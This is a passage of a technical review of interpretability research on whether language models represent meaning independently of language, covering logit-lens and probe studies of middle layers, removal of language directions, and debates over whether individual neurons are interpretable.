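Yang and colleagues tested this prediction on Gemma 4 E2B, a language model with 35 layers. Each of the 18 "concepts" they tested was a pair of languages, such as English and Spanish, with 80 word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre". For each language pair, they computed the difference between the representations of the two words in every word pair, then averaged the cosine over all 3,160 combinations of these differences. They then made the activation function in the last feed-forward block linear and measured again.

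The score rose for all 18 concepts, and the mean rose from 0.207 to 0.242. Yang and colleagues also trained a probe on half of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart, then tested it on the other half. Its average accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.3 per cent, though accuracy fell slightly for French and Spanish.

They call this an ablation, but it switches on many neurons that would have been off and doesn't silence any. For example, if a gated neuron has a gate total of −4 and an input total of 2, the intervention changes its activation from about −0.1 to −8.

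The result matters for studies that treat a fall in performance after an ablation as evidence of abstraction. Suppose some neurons store exceptions, such as Spanish phrases that don't translate word for word. Silencing these neurons would worsen the model's predictions and raise perplexity. But the exceptions also made the difference vectors disagree, so without them the model would be more abstract by the cosine measure. A rise in perplexity therefore shows that the model needed the neurons, but not whether they made its representations more or less abstract.

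This result does not refute Chen and colleagues, because they silenced selected neurons throughout the model, while Yang and colleagues altered one block at the end. The gain of 0.035 is also small, and it measures how consistently a model represents the difference between two languages, which is nearly the opposite of representing meaning independently of language. An experiment could combine the two approaches by silencing the shared neurons and then checking whether the difference between the model's representations of "big" and "small" still agrees with the difference between those of "grand" and "petit". If the shared neurons carry the meaning, this agreement should fall more than it does after equally harmful damage elsewhere in the model.

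### What artificial languages leave out

*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* uses only two languages, which have no grammar and spell Paris the same way. Blum and colleagues think their main findings do not depend on these simplifications, but transfer looks much harder in a recent experiment with real text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They removed chosen facts from the Persian text and then tested the model on 500 facts, each with the right answer and four similar wrong ones.

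| Persian text used in training | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All of it | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 32.4% |
| With those sentences replaced by neutral ones about the subject | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of random text | 47.2% |

With every mention of the subject removed, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9 per cent of the questions about facts it knew in English, and 24.4 per cent of those about facts it didn't know. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The English-only model had almost no gap between the two groups, so some knowledge transferred, though not much. When the wrong answers were random instead of similar to the right one, accuracy on the known facts rose to 49.9 per cent, because the model could often pick a plausible answer without knowing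 the fact.

The table also shows how hard it is to keep a fact out of real text. For example, removing every sentence that linked a person to a birthplace left many of the facts recoverable, probably because the person and the birthplace appeared in neighbouring sentences. Transfer was also higher for famous subjects, which the artificial data does not include. Subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text hardly transferred at all, while those that appeared between 1 and 10 million times reached 51 per cent.

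Persian text has its own script and tends to cover different subjects, so Blum and colleagues would expect a model to represent it separately from English. However, Oji and colleagues did not compare internal states, and their results may have a simpler explanation. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian script may not recognise it, even if it has a shared representation of Einstein. The neutral sentences supplied the name and made the results worse, which counts against this explanation, but so much repetitive text could itself have harmed the results.

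Both experiments test the model on one fact at a time. A model might learn in Greek which city Eleni was born in, and in Spanish which country that city is in. Neither experiment tests whether merged representations would let the model combine these facts to name the country where she was born.

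## Whether the middle layers are free of language

In a common picture of multilingual models, the first layers turn the words of a particular language into meanings, the middle layers work with those meanings, and the last layers turn the result back into words. This fits the earlier experiments, where most of the sharing between languages was in the middle layers. A rival view is that the middle layers work in English, the language of most training text, and the other layers translate to and from it. Shared features can form without English, as in one of Harrasse and colleagues' small models, but models trained mainly on English may still use it. Both views also have to explain why researchers can identify a text's language from any layer.

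### English words on the way to Chinese

The current dispute began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). They prompted Llama 2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, with four French words and their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word for the model to translate. For example, the correct translation of "fleur" (flower) was "花".

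To follow the answer as it formed, they used the logit lens, which scores the possible next tokens from the state h of an earlier layer instead of the last one:

probabilities = softmax(U × norm(h))

Here U holds one output vector for every token, norm is the model's final normalization, and softmax turns scores into probabilities, as in the toy model with four words. The result is the set of probabilities the model would give for the next token if it stopped at that layer.

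In the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers, the lens gave nearly uniform probabilities in the first 40 layers. The English word was the most probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because the model was trained on so much English. They don't conclude that the model translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese, because most of a middle-layer state points in directions that hardly affect the scores of words, and the logit lens can't detect anything stored there.

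*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* argues for the stronger view. It tested four large models as they wrote in other languages, checking whether the logit lens gave each word's English equivalent at some point. For Chinese, this happened for 71 per cent of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41 per cent in Aya 23 35B, which has much more multilingual training. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as the French "du" and "le" usually did not.

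The same paper also tested steering the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to their internal states. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal space, in which the vector's language should hardly matter. However, a model that handles English best may form its clearest representation of "animal" from English sentences, so English vectors could work best in a shared space too.

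### A hub with a dominant language

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose a third view, named after a theory of the human brain. On this view, a model puts inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code or images. The dominant language of the training data then makes this shared space partly readable through the logit lens. Their main test is whether

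similarity(sentence, its translation) > similarity(sentence, an unrelated sentence in the other language)

Chinese and English sentences passed this test most clearly in the middle layers. The logit lens produced English when Llama was given Chinese text, but it produced Chinese when Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, was given English text. BLOOM, whose training languages were more balanced, had no clear intermediate language, although translations still had similar states. So English has no special role in general, and a model can have a shared space that no language dominates.

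Wu and colleagues also tested whether models use the shared space. They tried to turn the 3 in sums such as "4 = 1 + 3" into a 2 by adding the difference between the states for the English words "two" and "three" to the models' internal states. At the best strength, the models wrote "4 = 1 + 2 + 1" more than 90 per cent of the time. Merely pushing the models towards another digit would not explain the extra 1. In another test, the difference between the states for "good" and "bad" changed the mood of Spanish and Chinese text about as well when the words were in English as when they were in the language of the text, unlike the topic vectors.

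English is still prominent in newer models. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, found that English was the leading language in Qwen3-32B until about layer 55 of 64, whatever the language of the prompt. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) likewise finds that internal states during reasoning are closer to the English ones for languages with plenty of training data.

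Tamo and colleagues then trained only Qwen's last two layers. On multiple-choice questions with English instructions, the share of answers in the language of the question rose from 8 to nearly 100 per cent, while the similarity between languages in the middle layers stayed almost the same. The output language can therefore change greatly without any change to the middle layers, as the common picture predicts.

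### Three probes and one state

Much of the evidence for English depends on the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to states that still have many layers to go. The tuned lens corrects for this by first translating a state into the form that the last layer would produce:

probabilities = softmax(U × norm(A × h + b))

Researchers train the matrix A and the vector b separately for each layer to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final state. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided this lens because, if a state resembles English now but will lead to Chinese, training makes the lens output Chinese and hides the resemblance to English they were looking for.

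A third kind of probe does not use words at all. Researchers collect a layer's states on texts in each language and fit a bell-shaped cloud, a Gaussian distribution, to each language's states. For a new state h, they compute

probability of French = density of the French cloud at h / sum of the densities of all clouds at h

The clouds together form a Gaussian mixture model. This probe measures which language's texts usually produce states like h, even if h is far from producing a word in that language.

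An invented example shows how the three probes can name three languages for one state. Suppose a model is translating the Turkish "çiçek" into the French "fleur", and its state in some middle layer is (2, 1). The output vectors are (1, 0) for "flower", (0, 1) for "fleur" and (−1, 0) for "çiçek". Leaving out normalization, the probes work as follows:

- The logit lens multiplies the state by each output vector, which gives scores of 2 for "flower", 1 for "fleur" and −2 for "çiçek".
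- The later layers tend to halve the first number and triple the second, so the tuned lens changes the state to (1, 3). The scores are now 1, 3 and −1.
- The clouds have their centres at (0, 1) for English, (2, 4) for French and (3, 1) for Turkish, and a variance of 1 in each direction. The squared distances from the state are 4, 9 and 1.

| Probe | English | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 72% | 27% | 1% |
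| Tuned lens | 12% | 87% | 2% |
| Clustering probe | 18% | 1% | 81% |

The state lies among those that Turkish text produces, currently lines up best with an English word, and will lead to a French one. The probes' results are all correct, so there is no single answer to which language the model is "in".

### How real models compare

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared these probes on the same states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. When a prompt had no fixed answer, they used the lenses to generate short continuations from a middle layer and a separate program to identify their language.

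On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the raw logit lens consistently gave much more probability to English than the tuned lens or the clustering probe did. The clustering probe also showed languages mixing earlier in the network. The gap between the probes was especially large in Llama 3.1 and smaller in Apertus, the most multilingual model tested. Training did not close the gap. In the two model families with available checkpoints, the logit lens and the clustering probe seldom agreed on the main language at any stage of training.

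Bayazit and colleagues attribute the extra English to the output vectors, which make English words easy to decode from a middle-layer state even if that state lies among those for another language. This matters most when the probe can choose any word. English was less prominent in their translation tests, which compared only the known translations of a word. The tuned lens may instead understate English, for the reason Wendler and colleagues gave.

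How much English the logit lens shows still depends partly on the model. With the same lens and the same translation tasks, Llama 2 gave more probability to English words than Aya 23 or Apertus did. But the lens uses each model's own output vectors, so the difference could come from how close the vectors for English words are to the model's internal states, rather than from the language the model computes in. Bayazit and colleagues point out that no one can observe the internal language directly to check which probe is right. The logit lens alone therefore can't show whether a model thinks in English.

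### Language in every layer

Martins and Dunn tested whether the middle layers lose information about the input's language. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. They averaged the states of each sentence's tokens to get one vector per sentence, then averaged each language's sentence vectors to get a centre for that language.

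In the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99 per cent of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language, although the groups overlapped slightly more in the middle. Transcripts of TED talks gave similar results. If a layer kept only the meaning, a sentence would be about equally far from all three centres.

They also trained a classifier to identify the language of a sentence from each layer, using 5,000 sentences in each of about 200 languages. Its average F1 score, which falls with both missed sentences and false matches, was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in every other layer. Random guessing would score below 0.01.

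These results show that the middle layers retain some trace of the language, at least in this model. But this is a single small model, and averaging over tokens makes language easier to recover. Suppose the states of single tokens are shifted towards their own language by 0.3 units, with random variation of 1 unit. Guessing which of two languages a single token came from would then be right only 62 per cent of the time. Averaging 25 independent tokens reduces the variation to 0.2 units and raises the figure to 93 per cent. A layer can therefore carry very little information about language at each token and still allow almost perfect identification of a sentence's language.

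Some of the information about language may also be left over from the spelling. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, traces of a Thai or Portuguese token can persist unless a block cancels them. Another of Martins and Dunn's experiments suggests that the model also adds information from the context. They took 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana", and put a sentence in a known language before each. The vector for the ambiguous words moved towards that language, and it moved more in the middle layers than in the first and last. The spelling was the same each time, so the shift came from the context.

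### Close to its own language and close to its translation

Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the main factor in how the model organises sentences. But their measurements are also compatible with a shared space for meaning, as another invented example shows. Suppose the first number in a state is the same for all text, the second represents content, and the third is 5 for English and −5 for Chinese. An English sentence might then have the state (100, 3, 5).

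| Compared with | State | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated English sentence | (100, −3, 5) | 0.998 |
| Its Chinese translation | (100, 3, −5) | 0.995 |
| An unrelated Chinese sentence | (100, −3, −5) | 0.993 |

The English sentence is closer to unrelated English sentences than to its Chinese translation, so a test like Martins and Dunn's would show the languages as separate. It is also closer to its translation than to unrelated Chinese sentences, so it passes Wu and colleagues' test for a shared space. Subtracting each language's average would make the representations of the sentence and its translation identical.

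The centres in Martins and Dunn's experiment are averages over all sentences, so most of the content cancels out. Comparing a sentence with these averages can show that the sentence carries information about language, but not how much content it shares with its translation. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their results do not rule out language-free concepts in these layers.

High similarity between languages is also weaker evidence than it looks. Tamo and colleagues report similarities of about 0.95 to 0.99 between English and most other languages in the middle layers of Qwen3-32B. But in the invented example, even unrelated sentences in different languages score 0.993, because every state contains the same large number. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using unrelated sentences as a comparison.

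### Removing the language components

Defenders of the common picture can reply that a model may carry information about language without using it to solve a problem. Researchers can test this by removing the information and checking whether the model still reasons as well.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, did this with ten models and eleven languages. They averaged a model's states on maths problems in each language and found the few directions in which these averages differ most. During the test, they changed each state on the prompt as follows:

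new state = h − λ × (part of h that lies in the language directions)

If the state is (4, 3) and the second number represents language, removing all of the language part (λ = 1) gives (4, 0), and removing 30 per cent of it (λ = 0.3) gives (4, 2.1). The main experiments removed at most 40 per cent of the language part in the middle layers, and strengthened it by up to 40 per cent in the upper layers to keep the answer in the right language.

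Average scores on MGSM, a set of school maths problems, rose in all ten models, by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. Scores also rose on tests of common sense and general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can separate reasoning from language, and that information about language interferes with reasoning.

The gains are less impressive because they chose the strengths by searching for the values that gave the best results. The search range included zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so the search will tend to find a small improvement even if the directions have nothing to do with language. They report no comparison with random directions, which would show how much improvement the search produces on its own.

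Removing more of the language part raised the maths scores further but led the models to answer in English. Even when less was removed, the states for other languages moved towards the English ones, which hardly moved. So the method may have made the states more English rather than more neutral.

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined both problems, starting with whether the method removes the information. After they removed the language directions completely, a newly trained probe could still tell the eleven languages apart more than 99.7 per cent of the time in all four models tested. A probe trained before the removal did much worse, scoring between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the models. The old probe's failure could have been mistaken for proof that the information was gone, when that probe could just no longer detect it.

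They then tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B and counted how many answers were both correct and in the language of the problem.

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Version with the most correct answers | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Removing a single direction | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The version that was best at maths gave many of its answers in the wrong language. Removing a single direction did slightly better on maths and language combined, but the gain was only 1.6 points for the best of 37 versions, which could easily be luck. Punglia and colleagues note that their procedure differs from Zhao and colleagues' original, so the change of language does not explain the gains Zhao and colleagues found. The original intervention had slightly increased the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in the right language.

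A change to the prompt had similar effects. When Punglia and colleagues left the problem in its original language but put the worked examples and the cue for the answer in English, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points, and most of its answers changed language. With another model, GLM-Z1, they also added an instruction to answer in the original language. Its accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent with the original prompts to 74.6 per cent, and 97 per cent of its answers were in the right language. An English context can therefore improve accuracy in maths even when no information about language is removed. These results fit the idea that the models reason better when their states are closer to English at least as well as they fit the idea that the models reason better without language.

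Since nearly all the information about language survived the removal, these experiments can't show whether the models reason without using it. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that in a different kind of model, which matches images with text, removing the direction for language from the output hardly changed how well the model found matches. The differences between languages that did affect the matching arose earlier in the network. So a probe can find information about language in a place where that information has little effect on the model's performance.

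Erasing content instead of language gives clearer evidence that the middle layers are shared between languages. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to make Llama 3.1 forget chosen facts by intervening at one layer at a time. At layer 16, the model's accuracy on those facts fell to zero, even in languages not used for the erasure, while its accuracy in English on the facts it was meant to keep was still 79 per cent. At layer 30, the erasure failed, leaving accuracy on the chosen facts at 86 per cent in English and 69 per cent in German. At layer 2, the erasure also destroyed knowledge that the model was meant to keep. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that removing a component shared by all languages erased a fact in all of them, while removing language-specific components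 had more selective effects.

### What "language-independent" can mean

In the strictest sense, a state is language-independent if nothing in it reveals the language of the text. The evidence does not suggest that whole middle-layer states meet this definition, and there is little reason to expect them to, because a model that has to answer a Thai question in Thai must retain information about the language somewhere.

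In a weaker sense, the middle layers are free of language if their state has separate parts for content and language. Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments support this for simple words. This can be true even if the language can be recovered from the whole state.

For functional abstraction, the most important sense of "language-independent" concerns how the later layers use a representation. A representation is language-independent in this sense if changing its language leaves the content of the answer unchanged, and changing its content changes the answer in the same way in every language. A probe cannot establish this by reading a state, because language independence in this sense depends on how the rest of the model responds to that state. Patching, exchanging features and erasing facts can test it, and all three have given positive results for some words, operations and facts.

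A representation could meet this condition and still lie closer to English than to other languages. To find out whether the middle layers use English words or only concepts that resemble them, researchers could test distinctions that English doesn't make. French "tu" and "vous" can both become "you" in English, but Spanish distinguishes "tú" from "usted". Suppose researchers copy the middle-layer state from a French sentence with "vous" into the model as it translates the same sentence with "tu" into Spanish. If the translation changes from "tú" to "usted", the copied state must contain a distinction that the English word "you" would have lost.

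## Whether single neurons are the right thing to study

Many ablation experiments treat a set of neurons as a stand-in for a concept, a pattern or a language. That is reasonable only if the neurons in the set do little else. For several years most interpretability researchers thought neurons did many other things as well, which is why many turned to learned features instead. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons and found them much more specialized than researchers had thought. Critics replied that the finding depends on the model, the text and what counts as specialized.

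### The case against neurons

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the cause was superposition, which their group had already produced in toy networks. It arose there when each feature was rare in the training data, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of the 512 neurons into 4,096 features, which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

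Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that, for AlexNet, an older image network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most.

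Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways they can arise. For example, a network could represent two features with two neurons, giving one feature the pattern (1, 1) and the other the pattern (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because the patterns are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons.

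Bricken and colleagues give an even simpler example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct word. If the neuron comes on in only one context, the model can predict that word exactly, but in the other contexts it can only narrow the answer to three equally likely words. Its average loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron comes on in two contexts, the model can always narrow the answer to two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours a neuron that responds to two contexts, even though a single neuron has no others to overlap with.

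Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlap of this kind in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also thinks the drawbacks of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits, and notes that a method for splitting a model's parameters into parts finds fewer active parts in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. If this is right, it removes one reason to distrust neurons, but the reason in the one-neuron example remains.

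### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons can also be judged by whether a few of them account for what a model does. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". They ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each contributes to the lead of the right verb over the wrong one. Then they left the top neurons alone, set all the others to their averages, and computed

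faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit − lead with no neurons) / (lead in the intact model − lead with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. Suppose the right verb leads by 4 points in the intact model, by 0 with every neuron at its average, and by 3.8 with only the circuit working. The faithfulness is 0.95. A second test does the reverse and sets only the circuit to its averages, which should destroy the lead.

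About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, so circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, which adds the neurons' contributions together. Circuits built from the neurons' activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output. Neurons also have an advantage over features because they are parts of the model itself and leave no reconstruction error to explain.

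However, the sentences follow four templates, and the attention blocks keep running throughout. So 200 neurons are enough for the neurons' part of one narrow task, but they don't fully explain how the model handles number, let alone a concept of plurality.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their program selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, they could change the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

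The automatic labels of individual neurons are less neat than the group names. One neuron in the "capital" group is labelled as specific to English and another as multilingual. A "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston. One neuron that helps the model say "Austin" is labelled "words ending in 'un'", so a neuron can evidently help produce a city's name without representing the city.

### One main job

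Cammarata's October 2026 essay makes a much broader claim. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, because a gated neuron adds its output vector when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

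On this account, most neurons that look mixed developed in stages during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. Image networks with too few neurons formed coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and networks with more neurons could distinguish the kinds. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer was notorious for its mixed neurons. With ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

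The estimate for language models depends heavily on how one decides whether a neuron is specific. A neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, so it looks less specific if weak activations count. A reader who knew only that a neuron responds to "iy" and to "do it yourself" might well call these unrelated. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices, such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two. Cammarata thinks that last choice matters little in interpretability, but it matters a good deal for the question of whether models have concepts that don't belong to any language.

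Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, leaving 320 of 4,096, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2, perplexity would have risen from about 7.4 to about 7.8.

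This is good evidence that predicting ordinary text depends mostly on strong activations, but weaker evidence about abilities that ordinary text rarely requires. For instance, Qwen3-8B without its keystone neurons still predicted web text fairly well but scored zero on every test.

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and how later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into modes with different roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

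- Given a description, a language model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage activates the neuron or is random text.
- A language model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the guesses in place of the silenced neuron repaired 73 per cent of the damage that a replacement could repair.
- From the description, a language model could write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text.

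The repair test is the most convincing of these, because the guessed values have to work in place of the neuron's real values inside the model. Distinguishing a passage from random text is a much easier test. The description "the *Titanic*" would pass it even if the neuron responded just as strongly to every shipwreck, and a claim about concepts depends on the difference between one ship and all shipwrecks.

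### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judged neurons by what they contribute to the output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more probable when it is active on two prompts, one about a program for cracking passwords (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (the Gospel of John). Judged only by its inputs, the neuron would be a clear example of a polysemantic neuron. An automatic description of when it is active doesn't mention the name.

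They found the word with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced. The logit lens scores a middle-layer state as if no layers remained. The J-lens first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do. Researchers work out how a tiny change to the state at one layer would change the final state at that token and all later ones, and average the answer over many positions in 1,000 texts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, and

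probabilities = softmax(U × norm(J × h))

where U and norm are the same as in the logit lens. The tuned lens also corrects for later layers, but its training aims to match the model's final predictions, whereas J measures the effect of a change. To read a neuron, one can put its output vector in place of the state h. The "John" neuron contributes through its negative activations, so one has to reverse the vector first.

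Averaging is the important step. Suppose a small push along a neuron's output vector changes the score of "John" by 3, 1 and 2 units in three texts, and the score of "password" by 4, −2 and −2. The averages are 2 for "John" and 0 for "password", so the lens shows "John", the word the neuron generally promotes, even though it promoted "password" more in the first text.

The lens is also limited to words that are single tokens, and its readings in roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version that mostly discards them. The matrix also depends on the texts used to compute it, as Elie points out in *J-space, open models*, an informal set of experiments that an AI model largely ran and wrote up.

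With this lens, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This differs strikingly from the 2023 scores, partly because they asked a different question. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron writes the same thing wherever it is active, apart from its sign. The early raters looked for something in common among the texts that activate a neuron, and would have found little to connect a Gospel with a password cracker. Cammarata gives a similar example, the *Titanic* neuron, which is active in apparently unrelated places where the next word is often "boat".

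A neuron can also contribute one word without representing one concept. The apostle John and the password-cracking program share only a name. If the neuron represented the apostle, silencing it should also harm answers about his brother James, even when those answers don't contain "John", and should not affect answers about password crackers. If it represented the name more generally, it might also make "Juan" more likely in a Spanish prompt and "约翰" more likely in a Chinese one. The J-lens reading doesn't show what the neuron represents, because the lens describes every vector as a list of tokens, whether the model uses that vector for a word or an idea.

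A vector tied to a word can also matter for reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that when researchers suppressed the part of the state that the J-lens can read, models could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. The "John" neuron's output may therefore affect more than word choice, but the evidence shows only what the neuron makes the model likely to say.

In an ablation study, researchers could easily mistake this neuron for something more abstract. Silencing it should make the model's answers worse in both religion and computing, so a search for neurons that matter in several subject areas could select it. Similarly, a search for neurons that matter in several languages could select one that makes the model output "Paris", because English, French and German spell the city's name the same way.

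Shone and Dunlap also answer two other objections to studying neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so neurons from different layers can sensibly be compared. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally relate to that fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even a neuron with a clear meaning may therefore not fully capture a broad category such as harm.

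### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, looking for the smallest share of neurons that kept the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many for each token.

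| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These are all dense models, which have no router and run every neuron on every token. Even the lowest share in Gemma 3 is far above the 7.8 per cent in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Part of the gap comes from how they counted, because that model has one expert that is always on, which they left untouched. With that expert's neurons included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule. If all the active neurons are ranked together, it needs 12 per cent.

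The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert receives only the tokens the router sends it, so if these are all of one kind, its neurons can't respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The model Tigges and colleagues tested may be different, because its routing depends much less on which token comes in, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on it.

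These results are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job. A model might use 286,000 neurons on a token, each with a single, very narrow role. That would fit Cammarata's picture, in which larger networks split broad neurons into more specific ones. But the replication does undermine the hope that a short list of neurons can explain what a large model is doing at any moment. Testing the 90 per cent figure requires labelling neurons, and inneratom-ai plans to do a study of this kind next.

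### The choice of text

A neuron can seem to have a single role because the test texts are too narrow to reveal its others. If a neuron responds to both French recipes and computer viruses, a researcher who tests it only on French cookery websites will see only the response to recipes. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues are based on, and proposes harder ones, including nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and sequences that follow an invented rule the model has to work out from the prompt. An explanation of a neuron should also help a researcher predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

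Invented rules are especially relevant to abstract concepts, because part of having a concept is being able to apply it to unfamiliar cases. A description may predict a neuron's activity well on ordinary web pages, where tipping points come with words like "threshold", but fail when the tipping point appears only in a series of numbers.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tries to make the interpretation of neurons depend less on unstated choices, without taking a side on whether neurons or features are the better unit to study. The method starts with a written list of everything that may vary in the test prompts. A program then generates the prompts, drawing each detail as often as it occurs in a large reference collection. Wilam applied the method to the programming language Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small code model, and followed the neurons through two trillion tokens of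 training.

To find out how neurons respond to the "for" that starts a loop, Wilam compares prompts that contain such a loop with prompts where the same word stands in a comment, in a string of text or in another grammatical role. Ordinary code shows how much each neuron's activation normally varies. Each neuron then gets one number:

response = (average activation on loops − average activation on "for" in other roles) / the neuron's ordinary spread

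If a neuron averages 4.6 on loops and 3.4 on other uses of the word, and its ordinary spread is 0.5, its response is (4.6 − 3.4) / 0.5 = 2.4. A neuron with the same averages and a spread of 10 has a response of 0.12. The concept's profile is the list of responses for all neurons.

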